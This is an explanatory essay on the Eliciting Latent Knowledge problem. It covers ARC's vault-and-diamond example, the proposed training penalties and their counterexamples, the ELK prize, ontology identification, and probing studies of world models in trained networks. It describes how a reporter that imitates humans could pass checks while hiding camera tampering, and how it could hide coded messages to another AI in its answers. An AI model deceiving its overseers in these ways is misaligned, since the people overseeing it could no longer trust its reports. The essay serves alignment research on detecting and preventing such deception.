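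The obvious gap in this plan is manipulation that nobody notices. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of a person who watches a ten-second advertisement and five years later devotes their life to making paperclips. A narrow reporter wouldn't flag the advertisement. The paper suggests comparing many possible futures that the person would rate equally good today. If the person cares about paperclips in almost none of them, a future in which they do is suspect. But an AI would have to answer questions about how things could have gone differently, and the paper calls it fairly plausible that this problem would remain unsolved even if narrow ELK were solved.

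### Better labels, and why they may not be enough

The original training data contains only the judgements of people who watched a video, so a reporter that imitates those people will always fit the data. The builder's next idea is to get labels from someone who knows more than the viewers.

#### A person who operates the vault

A trusted person could operate the machinery, try to fool observers, and then label what really happened. Suppose people could think of a hundred software flaws in the camera. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates the observer then gets the wrong answer in training, while the direct translator gets it right.

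The breaker responds with a better simulator, which uses the human net but reasons more thoroughly than any observer. It checks all hundred flaws and finds number 9. It can't be perfect, because some inferences are practically impossible. For example, if the operator encrypts a message, nobody can work out the text just by watching. But the simulator only has to do as well as the direct translator, which can't report tampering that the predictor has missed.

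The direct translator and the improved simulator then differ only after training. A much more capable AI might corrupt the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no person knows. The direct translator would report this, but the improved simulator wouldn't, because nothing in the human net links those actions to tampering.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a related approach for language models. During training, the model is told how good the oversight is, over a range of levels, with the aim of drawing on its knowledge of an ideal evaluator once it is in use. The breaker's worst-case reply is much the same, since a model could learn to imitate the most careful human evaluator and still miss whatever no human understands.

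#### AI help with science

If the problem is that people don't know enough about transistors, AI assistants could help them learn by proposing hypotheses, running experiments and explaining the results. To keep the assistants honest, researchers had proposed methods such as debate and iterated amplification, which break a hard task into pieces small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues assumed, for the sake of argument, that these methods work perfectly. An operator with such help could exploit the transistor flaw and label the result correctly, while a reporter limited to the old human net would get it wrong.

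The breaker answers that science may need far more computation than gradient descent to reach some kinds of knowledge. Gradient descent produced the predictor by making whatever small changes improved its forecasts, and nobody had to understand them. Science proceeds by changes that people understand. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a program that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might take much more computation.

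ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* says that people could eventually understand everything the predictor does, but might not manage it within the budget. The bad reporter then only has to reason as well as possible with the best human understanding achievable within that budget. The builder could still win this round with a good argument that groups of people with AI help can learn anything gradient descent can with a similar budget. Christiano and colleagues had no such argument, and they didn't prove the opposite either.

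#### Adopting the best model

The third strategy avoids this gap by using machine learning to improve the human net directly. In a method called imitative generalisation, a program searches through possible changes to what people believe. It scores each change by how well people would predict the data if they accepted it and how plausible they find it. The aim is to find the best Bayes net that the budget allows, which people would then use to operate the vault and label the results. This would work well if the search added a better account of transistors and left "diamond" and "robber" as they were.

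### When the best model has no node for "diamond"

The breaker replies that the best net may contain neither. The search selects for good predictions, and a net can predict video extremely well without any node that corresponds to a diamond. It might also keep a node with that label but with a different meaning, which would be worse if nobody noticed. People who adopted such a net could forecast every image and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room. They could label only what the camera shows. Christiano and colleagues call this counterexample ontology mismatch.

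Christiano and colleagues didn't conclude that the problem was insoluble. If aliens were simulating our universe and gave us the code, along with enough computing power to run it, we could watch the simulation and look for the parts that correspond to people and chairs. That might take only a few years, whereas working out our universe's rules by ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands. The right correspondence might be obvious once someone found it. But Christiano and colleagues wanted to say how people would recognise it for any net the breaker proposed, and they couldn't. If people searched only for a reporter that gave plausible answers, they might find a human simulator again.

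Friedl and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the AI's model has the same variables as the real environment, and that every question refers to one of them. They point out that without this assumption it isn't clear what an honest answer would be. If the AI has no variable for "diamond", someone has to decide which combination of its other variables represents a diamond before a reporter can give the AI's most probable value for it.

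Christiano and colleagues use *ontology identification* to mean the special case of ELK in which the network does inference in a probabilistic model that somehow corresponds to the human's model, and the main challenge is finding that correspondence. When ARC announced the report, it described the mapping between an AI's model and a human's as the core difficulty.

The standard example of a mismatch still involves physics, as when an AI thinks in atoms and people think in solid objects. Christiano and colleagues found this useful for simple examples but didn't think it very likely. Another possibility is an AI that makes long-term forecasts from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual person believes. They worried most about mismatches too messy to describe as a difference in level of detail. Researchers could recognise some of the structures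 inside the language models of 2021, but there were many they couldn't. The unrecognised structures might have been familiar concepts that nobody had found yet, or ways of processing information that have no short explanation.

A solution for Bayes nets might also fail on other kinds of predictor. For example, while making a forecast, a predictor might train a smaller model of how certain objects interact. The smaller model would have its own latent knowledge, and the reporter would have to solve a new instance of ELK to extract it. Christiano and colleagues had tentative ideas about such cases, but thought they couldn't test them properly until they understood the simpler problem. They were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

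ARC worked on this case first anyway, because the harder cases seemed likely to build on its solution. ARC suspected that better data alone wouldn't solve it, since the labels depend only on what a reporter answers. Training would probably have to take account of how the reporter reaches its answers, for instance by penalising some kinds of internal computation.

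## 2021 to 2022: trying to rule out the reporter that imitates humans

If the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on every training example, the answers alone can't tell gradient descent which one to find. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for differences in how the two reporters work. The usual tool for this is a regulariser, a penalty that designers add to the training loss. Training then minimises

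$$\text{loss on the answers} + \lambda \times \text{penalty},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. With perfect labels, both reporters do equally well on the first term and the penalty alone decides between them. Christiano and colleagues tried five penalties and found a counterexample to each, although some of the counterexamples are much weaker than others.

### Preferring short or fast reporters

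The human simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world and a way of drawing conclusions from it. The direct translator only needs a sort of dictionary that matches each human concept to a pattern in the predictor. The dictionary is presumably shorter, so a penalty on complexity should favour the translator. Weight decay, which penalises large parameters, is a common penalty of this kind.

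The trouble is that the dictionary's length depends on the predictor, while the human model's length doesn't. Suppose the human model takes 10 million bits to write down and covers 1,000 concepts. Suppose also that each dictionary entry takes 1,000 bits with a small predictor and grows in proportion to the predictor.

| Size of predictor | Human simulator | Translator for all 1,000 concepts | Translator for one concept |
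|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million bits | 1 million bits | 1,000 bits |
| 10 | 10 million | 10 million | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10 million | 100 million | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 10 million | 100 billion | 100 million |

Beyond size 10, the penalty favors the simulator. Christiano and colleagues also considered training a separate reporter for a single question. This helps because the simulator needs the whole human model to answer even one question well, but in the example it only raises the crossover from size 10 to size 10,000.

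Their Game of Life example shows why the entries might grow. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell with three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. People see only cell counts for large blocks. What they know about one kind of moving object fits on one line of a table: it has size 13, moves horizontally or vertically at speed 2, and occasionally comes out of a region of confused activity. The translator has to store the object's exact arrangement of cells. If the object had a million cells, that line would hardly change, but the translator might need about a million bits.

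A penalty on computation time has a similar problem. The simulator has to work through the human model to answer any question, whereas the translator can look the answer up. But if the predictor has $10^{13}$ nodes, a lookup might mean reading a great many of them. In the Game of Life, for example, the translator has to check every cell of a pattern.

The translator can still reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, an advantage that may last. Answering honestly might therefore take less computation than simulating a human, if the training data had enough questions that are hard to answer from the footage but easy for anyone who knows what happened. Such questions are difficult to find, because something like an encrypted message would probably be too hard for the predictor as well as the simulator. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a clever dataset would work,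 and they found this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones.

### Penalising reporters that wait for the video

The simulator needs the predicted camera footage, which the predictor works out last. The translator can often stop sooner. Suppose a thief takes the diamond at minute 5 and puts up a fake screen, which tears at minute 60. If the predictor simulates events in order, the translator can answer "gone" once the predictor has passed minute 5. The simulator can't answer until the predictor reaches minute 60, because its answer depends on whether people will see the tear.

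Designers could penalize a reporter for all the computation used to produce the activations it reads. They would also have to penalize the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could read only the raw inputs and redo the predictor's work without penalty.

This penalty gives the reporter a reason to stop early, but a dishonest reporter may be able to stop earlier than an honest one. A more careful thief might hack the camera at minute 5 so that it always shows the diamond, then take the diamond at minute 30 only if nobody can find out. An honest reporter has to wait until minute 30. Another reporter might stop as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is, so it would answer "safe" at minute 5. If this shortcut ever saves time during training, training may produce a reporter that uses it.

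### Preferring reporters that fit only one predictor

The translator depends on the details of one predictor. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, it might check whether node 38 equals node 187, a test that would give gibberish in a different predictor. The simulator reads only the nodes for the actions and the video, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. Designers could therefore penalise a reporter for working with many different predictors. They would estimate how many by searching for other predictors that make the reporter's answers look plausible.

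Christiano and colleagues justify this in terms of description length. Anyone who knows the human model and the dictionary knows a lot about the predictor, so the predictor and translator together might have a shorter description than the predictor and simulator, even if the translator alone is longer than the simulator.

A bad reporter can get around this penalty by memorising what the predictor should look like. It makes a few spot checks, then simulates a human as before if they pass and gives nonsense answers if they don't. It works with only one predictor, so it gets the lowest possible penalty.

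Memorising the predictor would add too much complexity if the predictor had a long description, but a predictor can be enormous and still have a short one. The Game of Life has the same three rules however many cells there are. If those rules take 1,000 bits, adding them to a simulator of 10 million bits makes almost no difference. The penalties on complexity, time and the number of predictors can therefore all fail in the same world.

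A realistic predictor also has to describe how the world starts out, including the people in it, and that description can't be short. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this would save the idea, but they considered the question open.

### Checking answers against one another

The simulator treats each scene separately and gives whatever answer a person would find convincing there. Its answers may be inconsistent across many scenes, just as two suspects' stories may not match when detectives question them in separate rooms. Complexity theory has a formal counterpart, in which a weak checker can verify far more by questioning two provers who can't confer than by questioning one.

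In Christiano and colleagues' example, some of the vault's plans read the same memory location repeatedly, which is a step towards corrupting the camera. For these plans, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering, while people, who see nothing odd, assign it 1%. Both assign a 1% chance to the vault stopping the thief. The diamond looks safe on camera if the vault stops the thief or the camera is tampered with, so the predictor predicts about a 50% chance that it will look safe.

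The simulator takes the predictor's forecast of the video and interprets it as a person would. When the diamond looks safe, a person finds tampering and a successful defence about equally likely, and sees no need to assume both. Over many such plans, the two reporters would give these totals:

| | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if the two were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
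| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.25% | 6% |

(The ELK report gives 0.5% for the simulator's "both", but the other numbers imply 0.25%.) According to the simulator, tampering and a safe diamond almost never occur together. People could notice this suspicious pattern and penalise it without knowing anything about memory chips.

A bad reporter could learn to hide the pattern. It would start with the simulator's answers, look for correlations that might give it away, and adjust the answers to remove them. To do this, it has to find where people's expectations are wrong, and running the full predictor many times to find out would take a lot of computation. But if the predictor is a trillion times larger than the human model, a model only twice the size of the human one might reveal the same mistakes with a tiny fraction of the computation. Christiano and colleagues described this argument as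 very far from watertight, and thought some consistency check might still give an honest reporter a large advantage.

They also found a similar weakness in de Blanc's 2011 translation method, which chooses the map under which the two models' predictions agree best. Suppose someone has hacked the camera to show the diamond forever. If the map translates this state as "the diamond is safe", the human model correctly predicts everything the camera shows afterwards. If the map translates it as "someone has hacked the camera", the predictions may agree less well, for instance because people expect hacks to go wrong now and then. The method would then prefer the false translation, whereas in the earlier example of the perfect fake, the true and false translations got the same score.

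### Ideas that still looked promising

Some of the penalties seemed nearly good enough. A reporter that takes the shortcut in the case of the careful thief may still translate honestly in other cases, so it may contain a translator. Christiano and colleagues hoped to extract the translator and discard the shortcuts.

Another idea was to store only a few facts about each concept instead of a full dictionary entry. If the predictor works with quarks, the reporter might record only that diamond is an arrangement of quarks that is rare, hard and sparkly and occurs in the Earth's mantle. It would then search for an arrangement that fits. This would make the translator much shorter, as long as the search didn't find a human simulator instead.

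Christiano and colleagues were most excited about asking why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room at minute 10 to be there at minute 11, and both reporters' answers will usually match that expectation. The translator's answers might be consistent because the predictor has a unit for each of the two facts and a strong connection between the units. The simulator's answers are consistent because it searches for a story that people would find consistent. The researchers wanted to train for a consistent reporter together with the reason for its consistency, and to prefer some reasons over others, but they acknowledged that they couldn't yet say what a reason was.

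If they had to protect a real vault at short notice, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. They expected a faulty reporter to give the answer a person would give, so a warning that a person wouldn't have given deserved attention even if only a few reporters gave it.

### The ELK prize

Early in 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for new strategies. To win a prize, a proposal had to deal with every counterexample ARC had listed so far. In the first round, the judges evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the end of the contest, there were 197 proposals, and ARC had awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, according to *ELK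 prize results*. ARC then grouped the main families of ideas by the new counterexamples it had found to them.

Some entrants noticed that the simulator gives the same answer whether the diamond is safe or the camera shows a perfect fake picture of it. They proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. But a reporter could vary its answers without being any more truthful, by using the predictor's activations as a source of random numbers to pick among the stories a person would think fit the video.

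Many others proposed rewarding answers that help a second AI, for example one that has to guess the predictor's activations. This risks steganography, in which the reporter hides messages to the second AI in its choice of words or in its answers to questions that nobody can check. Entrants tried to prevent this by allowing only a few fixed answers and requiring them to be consistent. But consistent answers can still include details that the video neither confirms nor rules out. If nothing on camera depends on what is happening on the far side of the Moon, a reporter can use its answers about the Moon as a code. Designers could ban questions about the Moon, but where tampering is plausible, the video doesn't show whether it happened, so a reporter could also use its answer about tampering as part of the code.

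Sam Marks proposed that small changes in the world should produce only small changes in the answers. In a series of thefts, for example, the fake screen might go up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two camera frames. The translator gives almost the same answers for the ninth and tenth attempts, while the simulator switches from "gone" to "there". But it is hard to measure how much the world has changed. Designers could measure the change in the predictor's activations, but a predictor that stores facts as sentences can represent a completely different world by adding the word "not", which barely changes the activations.

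Several proposals limited how much of the predictor a reporter could read:

- If the reporter chooses what to read, it can take the same kind of shortcut as in the case of the careful thief.
- If designers choose in advance, the translator may not find what it needs, because a predictor might store a given fact in a different place each time.
- If designers give many reporters random parts, and the simulator needs far fewer activations than the translator, then almost any part that is enough for translation is enough for simulation too.

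A related idea was to compress the predictor's state until it could still be used to answer people's questions but no longer revealed what the camera would show. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replied that the most efficient compression might be to simulate a person and keep only what that person would believe. It wasn't clear that this was computationally feasible, and ARC expected real compressors to use something like direct translation in places. Abram Demski's entry used the reporter to run experiments. An experimenter would change the predictor's state just enough to change one of the reporter's answers, rerun the later steps of the predictor's computation, and see what happened to the reporter's other answers.

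The entries included some tricks and counterexamples that were new to ARC, but ARC had already considered most of the general approaches. It hadn't expected so many people to arrive at the same ideas.

In the discussion of the results, one reader asked whether people could train many reporters and then pick out the honest one. This would still require a way to recognise it, and a precise enough test could serve as a penalty during training anyway. The reader hoped that honest reporters, being rarer, would stand out in unfamiliar situations. Another commenter replied that there are exponentially many ways to modify a human simulator, so an honest reporter would be just one of many unusual reporters.

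### Would a guaranteed method prove too much?

A response to ARC's request for feedback raised the possibility that no method could come with the guarantees people wanted. It described a hypothetical automated identifier that takes a predictor and correct labels for some easy cases, and produces a reporter. The reporter may wrongly answer "no", but it never wrongly answers "yes", and it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

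Since the new "yes" is certain to be correct, people can add that case to their labels and run the identifier again, perhaps with a new predictor and other sensors. If they can always find a suitable predictor, the process can't settle until the reporter answers every case correctly, so a limited set of easy labels would have produced a perfect oracle.

According to the response, this is suspicious because extending a concept to strange cases depends on what people want. Its example is a paragliding event that divided pilots into licensed and unlicensed. A very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence, and the people there had to decide how to classify the pilot based on what the distinction was for.

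In the comments, one of the authors described a robot surgeon that turns a dog into its own mirror image. All the dog's organs work, but it starves because its mirrored body can't use any food on Earth. A mirrored diamond would be as good as the original. The identifier would need some information about what people value in dogs and diamonds to determine that mirroring matters only for the dog. But the labels contained only plain facts, so it is unclear where that information would have come from. The authors were looking for a proof that such an identifier is impossible, and hadn't found one.

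Commenters questioned several steps. One pointed out that the reporter could keep improving forever without getting much better. For example, a reporter that can tell whether essays of up to 100,000 characters are about astrology might learn in each round only to ignore one more blank space at the end. It would solve new cases every time without learning anything about astrology. An author agreed that the guarantee might have to cover a certain share of the remaining cases.

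Another commenter objected to the assumption that people can always find a suitable predictor, since this requires the easy cases and the training to already contain all the necessary information. Others doubted that any "yes" could be completely certain. If each new label has an independent 99.9% chance of being correct, the chance that 1,000 of them are all correct is about 37%.

The most important reply for ELK was that the argument starts with questions that have definite answers but ends with cases in which the meaning of the question depends on people's values. ARC had excluded such cases from its narrow version of the problem. In such cases, a reporter could answer "ambiguous", and a planner could keep to plans for which the answer is clearly "yes". That would still leave many clear cases that people can't label themselves, such as a theft behind a perfect screen.

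The authors thought that recognising an ambiguous case would require knowledge of people's values. The dog example partly supports this, because "is the dog healthy?" seems unambiguous to anyone who has never heard of mirrored molecules. But the argument is a stronger objection to a method meant to extend concepts indefinitely than to one that only has to detect a stolen diamond.

### The forecast for 2022

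In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues expected that by the end of 2022 they would either be much closer to a solution or understand clearly what made the problem difficult. They had at first thought the core difficulty was finding any loss function that preferred the translator. But several of their ideas seemed to do this in the simplest cases, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty. They expected rapid, incremental progress, and thought that if they got stuck, the problem would look very different by then.

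At the end of 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had neither a strategy that worked in the worst case nor a proof that none existed. That November, it had released a paper on formalising the "presumption of independence", which it called an open problem central to its approach to ELK. The presumption is that two quantities are unrelated until someone finds a connection between them. A precise version might help define what counts as a reason for a network's behaviour, which ARC had been unable to do in its 2021 report. ARC's later work on detecting tampering builds on this idea.

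This seems to fall short of the major progress that Christiano had given a 25% chance, because the new problem was also unsolved and stating it didn't explain why the five penalties and the prize entries had failed. Someone who gives more credit for a better question might still say it fulfils the forecast.

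## What changed when the world model became a trained network

AIXI is purely theoretical, but anyone with enough computers can train a predictor. MIRI had mostly considered an agent whose model changes as it learns, while Christiano and colleagues considered a model produced by gradient descent. In an appendix to their report, they described this as mostly a difference in framing. They used "ontology identification" in roughly the same sense as earlier researchers, and wrote that anyone who thinks ELK is important should give MIRI significant credit for having worked on the problem long before.

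### The two problems compared

| | MIRI's problem (2014) | ELK (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| What determines the form of the model | The theorist's definition of the hypothesis space | Gradient descent, within a design that people choose |
| States | Precisely defined, and labelled if the theorist designs the format | Activations, with no list of what they stand for |
| When the ontology changes | While the agent is running | Mostly during training |
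| What people need to translate | A utility function | Answers to questions |
| Edge cases | Included, such as carbon-14 | Set aside in favour of plain facts, such as a theft |
| Main danger | The goal refers to nothing, or to the wrong thing | The reporter imitates people |
| Tools | Proofs and thought experiments | Also gradients, activations, interventions and the choice of training data |

The difference between goals and answers is small. If a reporter gave true answers about how much diamond there is in any situation, a diamond maximiser could use those answers as its utility function. Conversely, a utility function that is 1 when the diamond is in the vault and 0 otherwise answers the owners' question.

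AIXI's programs are no easier to read than a network. The formal setting had an advantage only because a theorist could replace those programs with something readable, such as a universe of classical atoms.

Leaving out the edge cases makes the problem easier but limits what a solution could do. Christiano and colleagues described Armstrong's model splintering as the other half of ontology identification, because it starts from a partial translation that already handles plain facts. Such a translation could be enough for the vault's owners, who could reject any plan with an unclear outcome. A diamond maximiser would have more trouble, because it searches for extreme outcomes and would probably find the edge cases.

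The change in timing helps in practice because a network with fixed parameters stays the same while people study it, whereas an ontological crisis can happen to a running agent when nobody is watching. But Christiano and colleagues expected that developers might have to keep training the predictor on increasingly sophisticated plans. Each round could change the predictor's ontology, so someone would have to recheck the translation.

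The danger that a system would learn to imitate humans was absent from the 2014 problem, because AIXI-atomic never sees human labels and so gains nothing by modelling a labeller. But this danger comes from learning from labels and has little to do with neural networks as such. Yudkowsky's strawberry learner already had the problem, and Christiano and colleagues considered his counterexample essentially the same as theirs.

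The largest change is that researchers can now record a network's activations, calculate how a small change to any of them would affect the output, and overwrite some of them to see what happens. Finding the diamond is easiest if one unit tracks whether it is there, because people can read that unit directly. In the hardest case, the translation from the network's activations to human concepts is more complicated than the predictor itself. Someone looking for "diamond" then has so much freedom in choosing a translation that they may invent the structure they hoped to find. Christiano and colleagues wanted to know how researchers would decide which interpretation was correct.

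The framing claim seems right that the question is still how to find de Blanc's $\phi$, but it understates how much the evidence has changed. People can now test a proposed translation on a working world model, which nobody could do in 2014. Christiano and colleagues also assumed less than MIRI had that a predictor's internal workings would look like a world model, and if they don't, there may be nothing to translate.

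### A board game and a street map

"World model" is a loose term. Zhu points out that even a policy that only outputs actions can be seen as implicitly containing a world model. Experiments therefore tend to use small worlds in which researchers know the true state at every moment.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and any discs caught between two of the opponent's change colour. The network was never shown a board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when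 the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

They then trained probes, small classifiers that take the network's activations as input, to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, against 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, they altered the activations until the probe's output showed one disc changed, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

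Simpler, linear probes did badly, with error rates above 20%. But *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points out that probing results depend on how one describes the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues had shown that linear probes work well if they are trained to predict whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black or white. Even in this case, where researchers knew exactly what they were looking for, they at first described it in the wrong terms.

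A high rate of legal moves is weak evidence that a model keeps track of a game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns rarely fill up before the end.

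"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposed stricter tests and applied them to transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, northwest, east". Some networks trained on the shortest routes, others on slightly altered versions of those routes, and others on random walks. Nearly all the turns the networks predicted were legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

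One of the new tests, called compression, compares two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. A network with a correct map should allow the same continuations after both. The random-walk network passed about half the time, and the others passed 10% of the time or less. When the researchers forced a detour by changing the turn 1% of the time, the shortest-route network's share of valid rides fell from 99% to about two thirds. They also tried to draw a map from the random-walk network's routes, and it had streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the street map.

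Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. They averaged the activations for each intersection and subtracted the overall average to get that intersection's characteristic direction in activation space. To test whether the network used these directions, they swapped the taxi's current position for one next to the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network then made the right move from the new position in more than half of the trials. The map also included the streets. For 77% of them, when the researchers inserted an intersection's direction and supplied a turn, the direction of the correct next intersection grew most.

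The network makes mistakes because it stores thousands of overlapping directions in a space of 1,600 numbers, which is called superposition. On long rides, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the true position gets weaker, and the network may make a turn that is legal only at some other intersection. In the compression test, Beckmann and colleagues could read the correct shared intersection from the activations for all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, including the 94 that failed the test. When they strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This is still well below 1, so a weak position signal at those points may not fully explain the failures.

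The network's training data made a great difference to what they found:

| Training routes | Compression score | Intersections readable with at least 90% accuracy | Streets recovered by a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Altered shortest | 0.05 | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 0.52 | 99.6% | 89.2% |

The 2024 criticism still looks fair for the networks trained on efficient routes. It was wrong about the random-walk network, which had a map but failed to use it. An overseer who judged a predictor only by its outputs could make the same mistake and conclude that it had no latent knowledge to elicit.

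Beckmann and colleagues also followed a smaller network through training. It first grouped intersections by which turns were legal there, and only later reliably told individual intersections apart. This is a small, real example of an ontology changing during training. A reporter trained early on to identify the taxi's intersection would have had little to translate.

### Kepler's model or Newton's

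Kepler could predict the planets' positions by fitting ellipses to their orbits. Newton later explained those orbits with a law of gravity that also applies to many other things. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits would be more like Kepler's method or Newton's. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

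They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, on the theory that a network that had learned Newton's mechanics would pick this up from a few examples. It did poorly. They used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers on each of five sets of solar systems, and got five different formulas. Newton's law is

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. One of the network's formulas was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include the distance at all. The same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times from a simple model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

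They found a possible explanation in Othello. When they trained networks to reconstruct the whole board, the reconstructed board was often wrong but still had the right legal moves. The networks seemed to treat boards with the same legal moves as similar, since the original training task required nothing more. Beckmann and colleagues found the same kind of grouping in the taxi network, but that network also had a separate direction for nearly every intersection, so grouping doesn't prove that the finer distinctions are missing. The worrying case for ELK is a predictor that actually merges two situations because they will always look the same on camera. No reporter could then determine from the predictor which one was true.

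*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the orbital result to how the network received its data. The 2025 study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started each bin with an unrelated random code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, with an $R^2$ of 0.86, and a network that can't measure distances well can hardly compute a force that depends on them. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the inputs during training, so that the network learned to cope with its own small errors. They then varied how many past positions it could see and used linear probes to look for both kinds of quantity.

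| Past positions visible | $R^2$ for the shape of the ellipse | $R^2$ for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

When given a long history, the network fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, but when given a short one it computed forces, as Newton did. The ellipse version was more accurate over long stretches, so anyone choosing the best predictor would have ended up with the model in which the force was harder to find.

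This is good news for the second of MIRI's 2014 questions, which types of world model allow ontology identification, because designers can influence a network's ontology through ordinary choices about its inputs. But the evidence comes from a simplified world. In Liu and colleagues' main dataset, every planet orbits a sun of the same strength, so the network never had to infer a mass, unlike the network in the 2025 study. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that probing requires people to know in advance what they are looking for. Liu's team knew about ellipses and forces, and the Othello and taxi researchers had the true board and map. Nobody has an equivalent reference for a predictor that models transistors better than people do.

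### What a capable agent has to know

The theorem in *General agents contain world models* concerns what an agent must know if it can achieve many different goals. The proof recovers the agent's knowledge from its choices. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 30% of the time, and the agent has two ways to succeed: step left and have the door open at most $k$ times in 100 presses, or step right and have it open more than $k$ times. A competent agent will choose the more likely outcome. As $k$ increases, its choice switches from right to left at around 30, which reveals the probability.

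Let $P$ be the true probability that an action leads from one particular state to another, and $\hat P$ the estimate recovered this way. Suppose the agent can handle goals with up to $n$ steps, and its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. Then

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the estimate of a 50% probability is off by at most about 7 percentage points. For a 1% probability, the bound is about 1.5 points, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent could therefore meet these conditions without knowing that the event is possible. This matters for tampering, which may depend on such rare events.

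In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals, in line with the theorem, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. The result doesn't apply to an agent that optimizes only for the next step, because such an agent can behave perfectly without revealing any of the probabilities.

The paper suggests that extracting models this way could help people oversee AI systems that know more than they do, and it cites the ELK report on the difficulty of such oversight. The method would help with only part of that difficulty, since the original theorem covers only fully observed environments whose states already have names. In the ELK report's example, the vault's owners need a reporter because they can't directly observe whether the diamond is there.

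Later work relaxes some of the conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* also covers agents that choose partly at random, although the estimates are then less accurate and the result requires $\delta$ to be below one half. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) derives separate guarantees for each transition between states, because real agents are better at some tasks than at others.

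### Have language models dissolved the problem?

Language models learn from human text and can discuss diamonds, sandwiches and suffering in plain English. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, that this should change people's minds about part of the alignment problem. He said that MIRI's researchers had expected it to be hard to specify a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can, and that GPT-4 came close to being such a function. He didn't claim that MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand human values, and he acknowledged that getting an AI to act on such a function is a separate problem.

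Yudkowsky replied that getting human values into an AI's predictions is different from getting them into its preferences, and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, had made a similar argument ten years earlier in the post *The genie knows, but doesn't care*.

The earlier writings give each side some support. In the strawberry example, a better understanding of people makes things worse, because it lets the learner discover that the labels depend on a button. But Soares also worried about a system that learns to value cheerful-looking dolls because its training data didn't include the fact that people need brains. A language model given an accurate description of the dolls would easily identify the problem. And much of the work on diamonds was about how to specify the goal at all, which comes before the question of whether an agent would adopt it.

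Neither side's argument settles what happens to ontology identification. In de Blanc's terms, Barnett's function is a good approximation to $U$, which rates situations described in human concepts, but it doesn't supply $\phi$, which produces that description from the AI's own model. The SmartVault already has something like Barnett's function, a model that imitates people's ratings of the predicted video. The vault fails because the video is misleading, and a model that was better at detecting misleading videos would still rate the theft highly if the fake were good enough.

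Finding human concepts in the world model would be much easier if the language model were also the predictor, because it might already represent the world in something close to those concepts. A short translation might then be enough. How far this holds for other kinds of network depends partly on whether different learners tend to form the same concepts.

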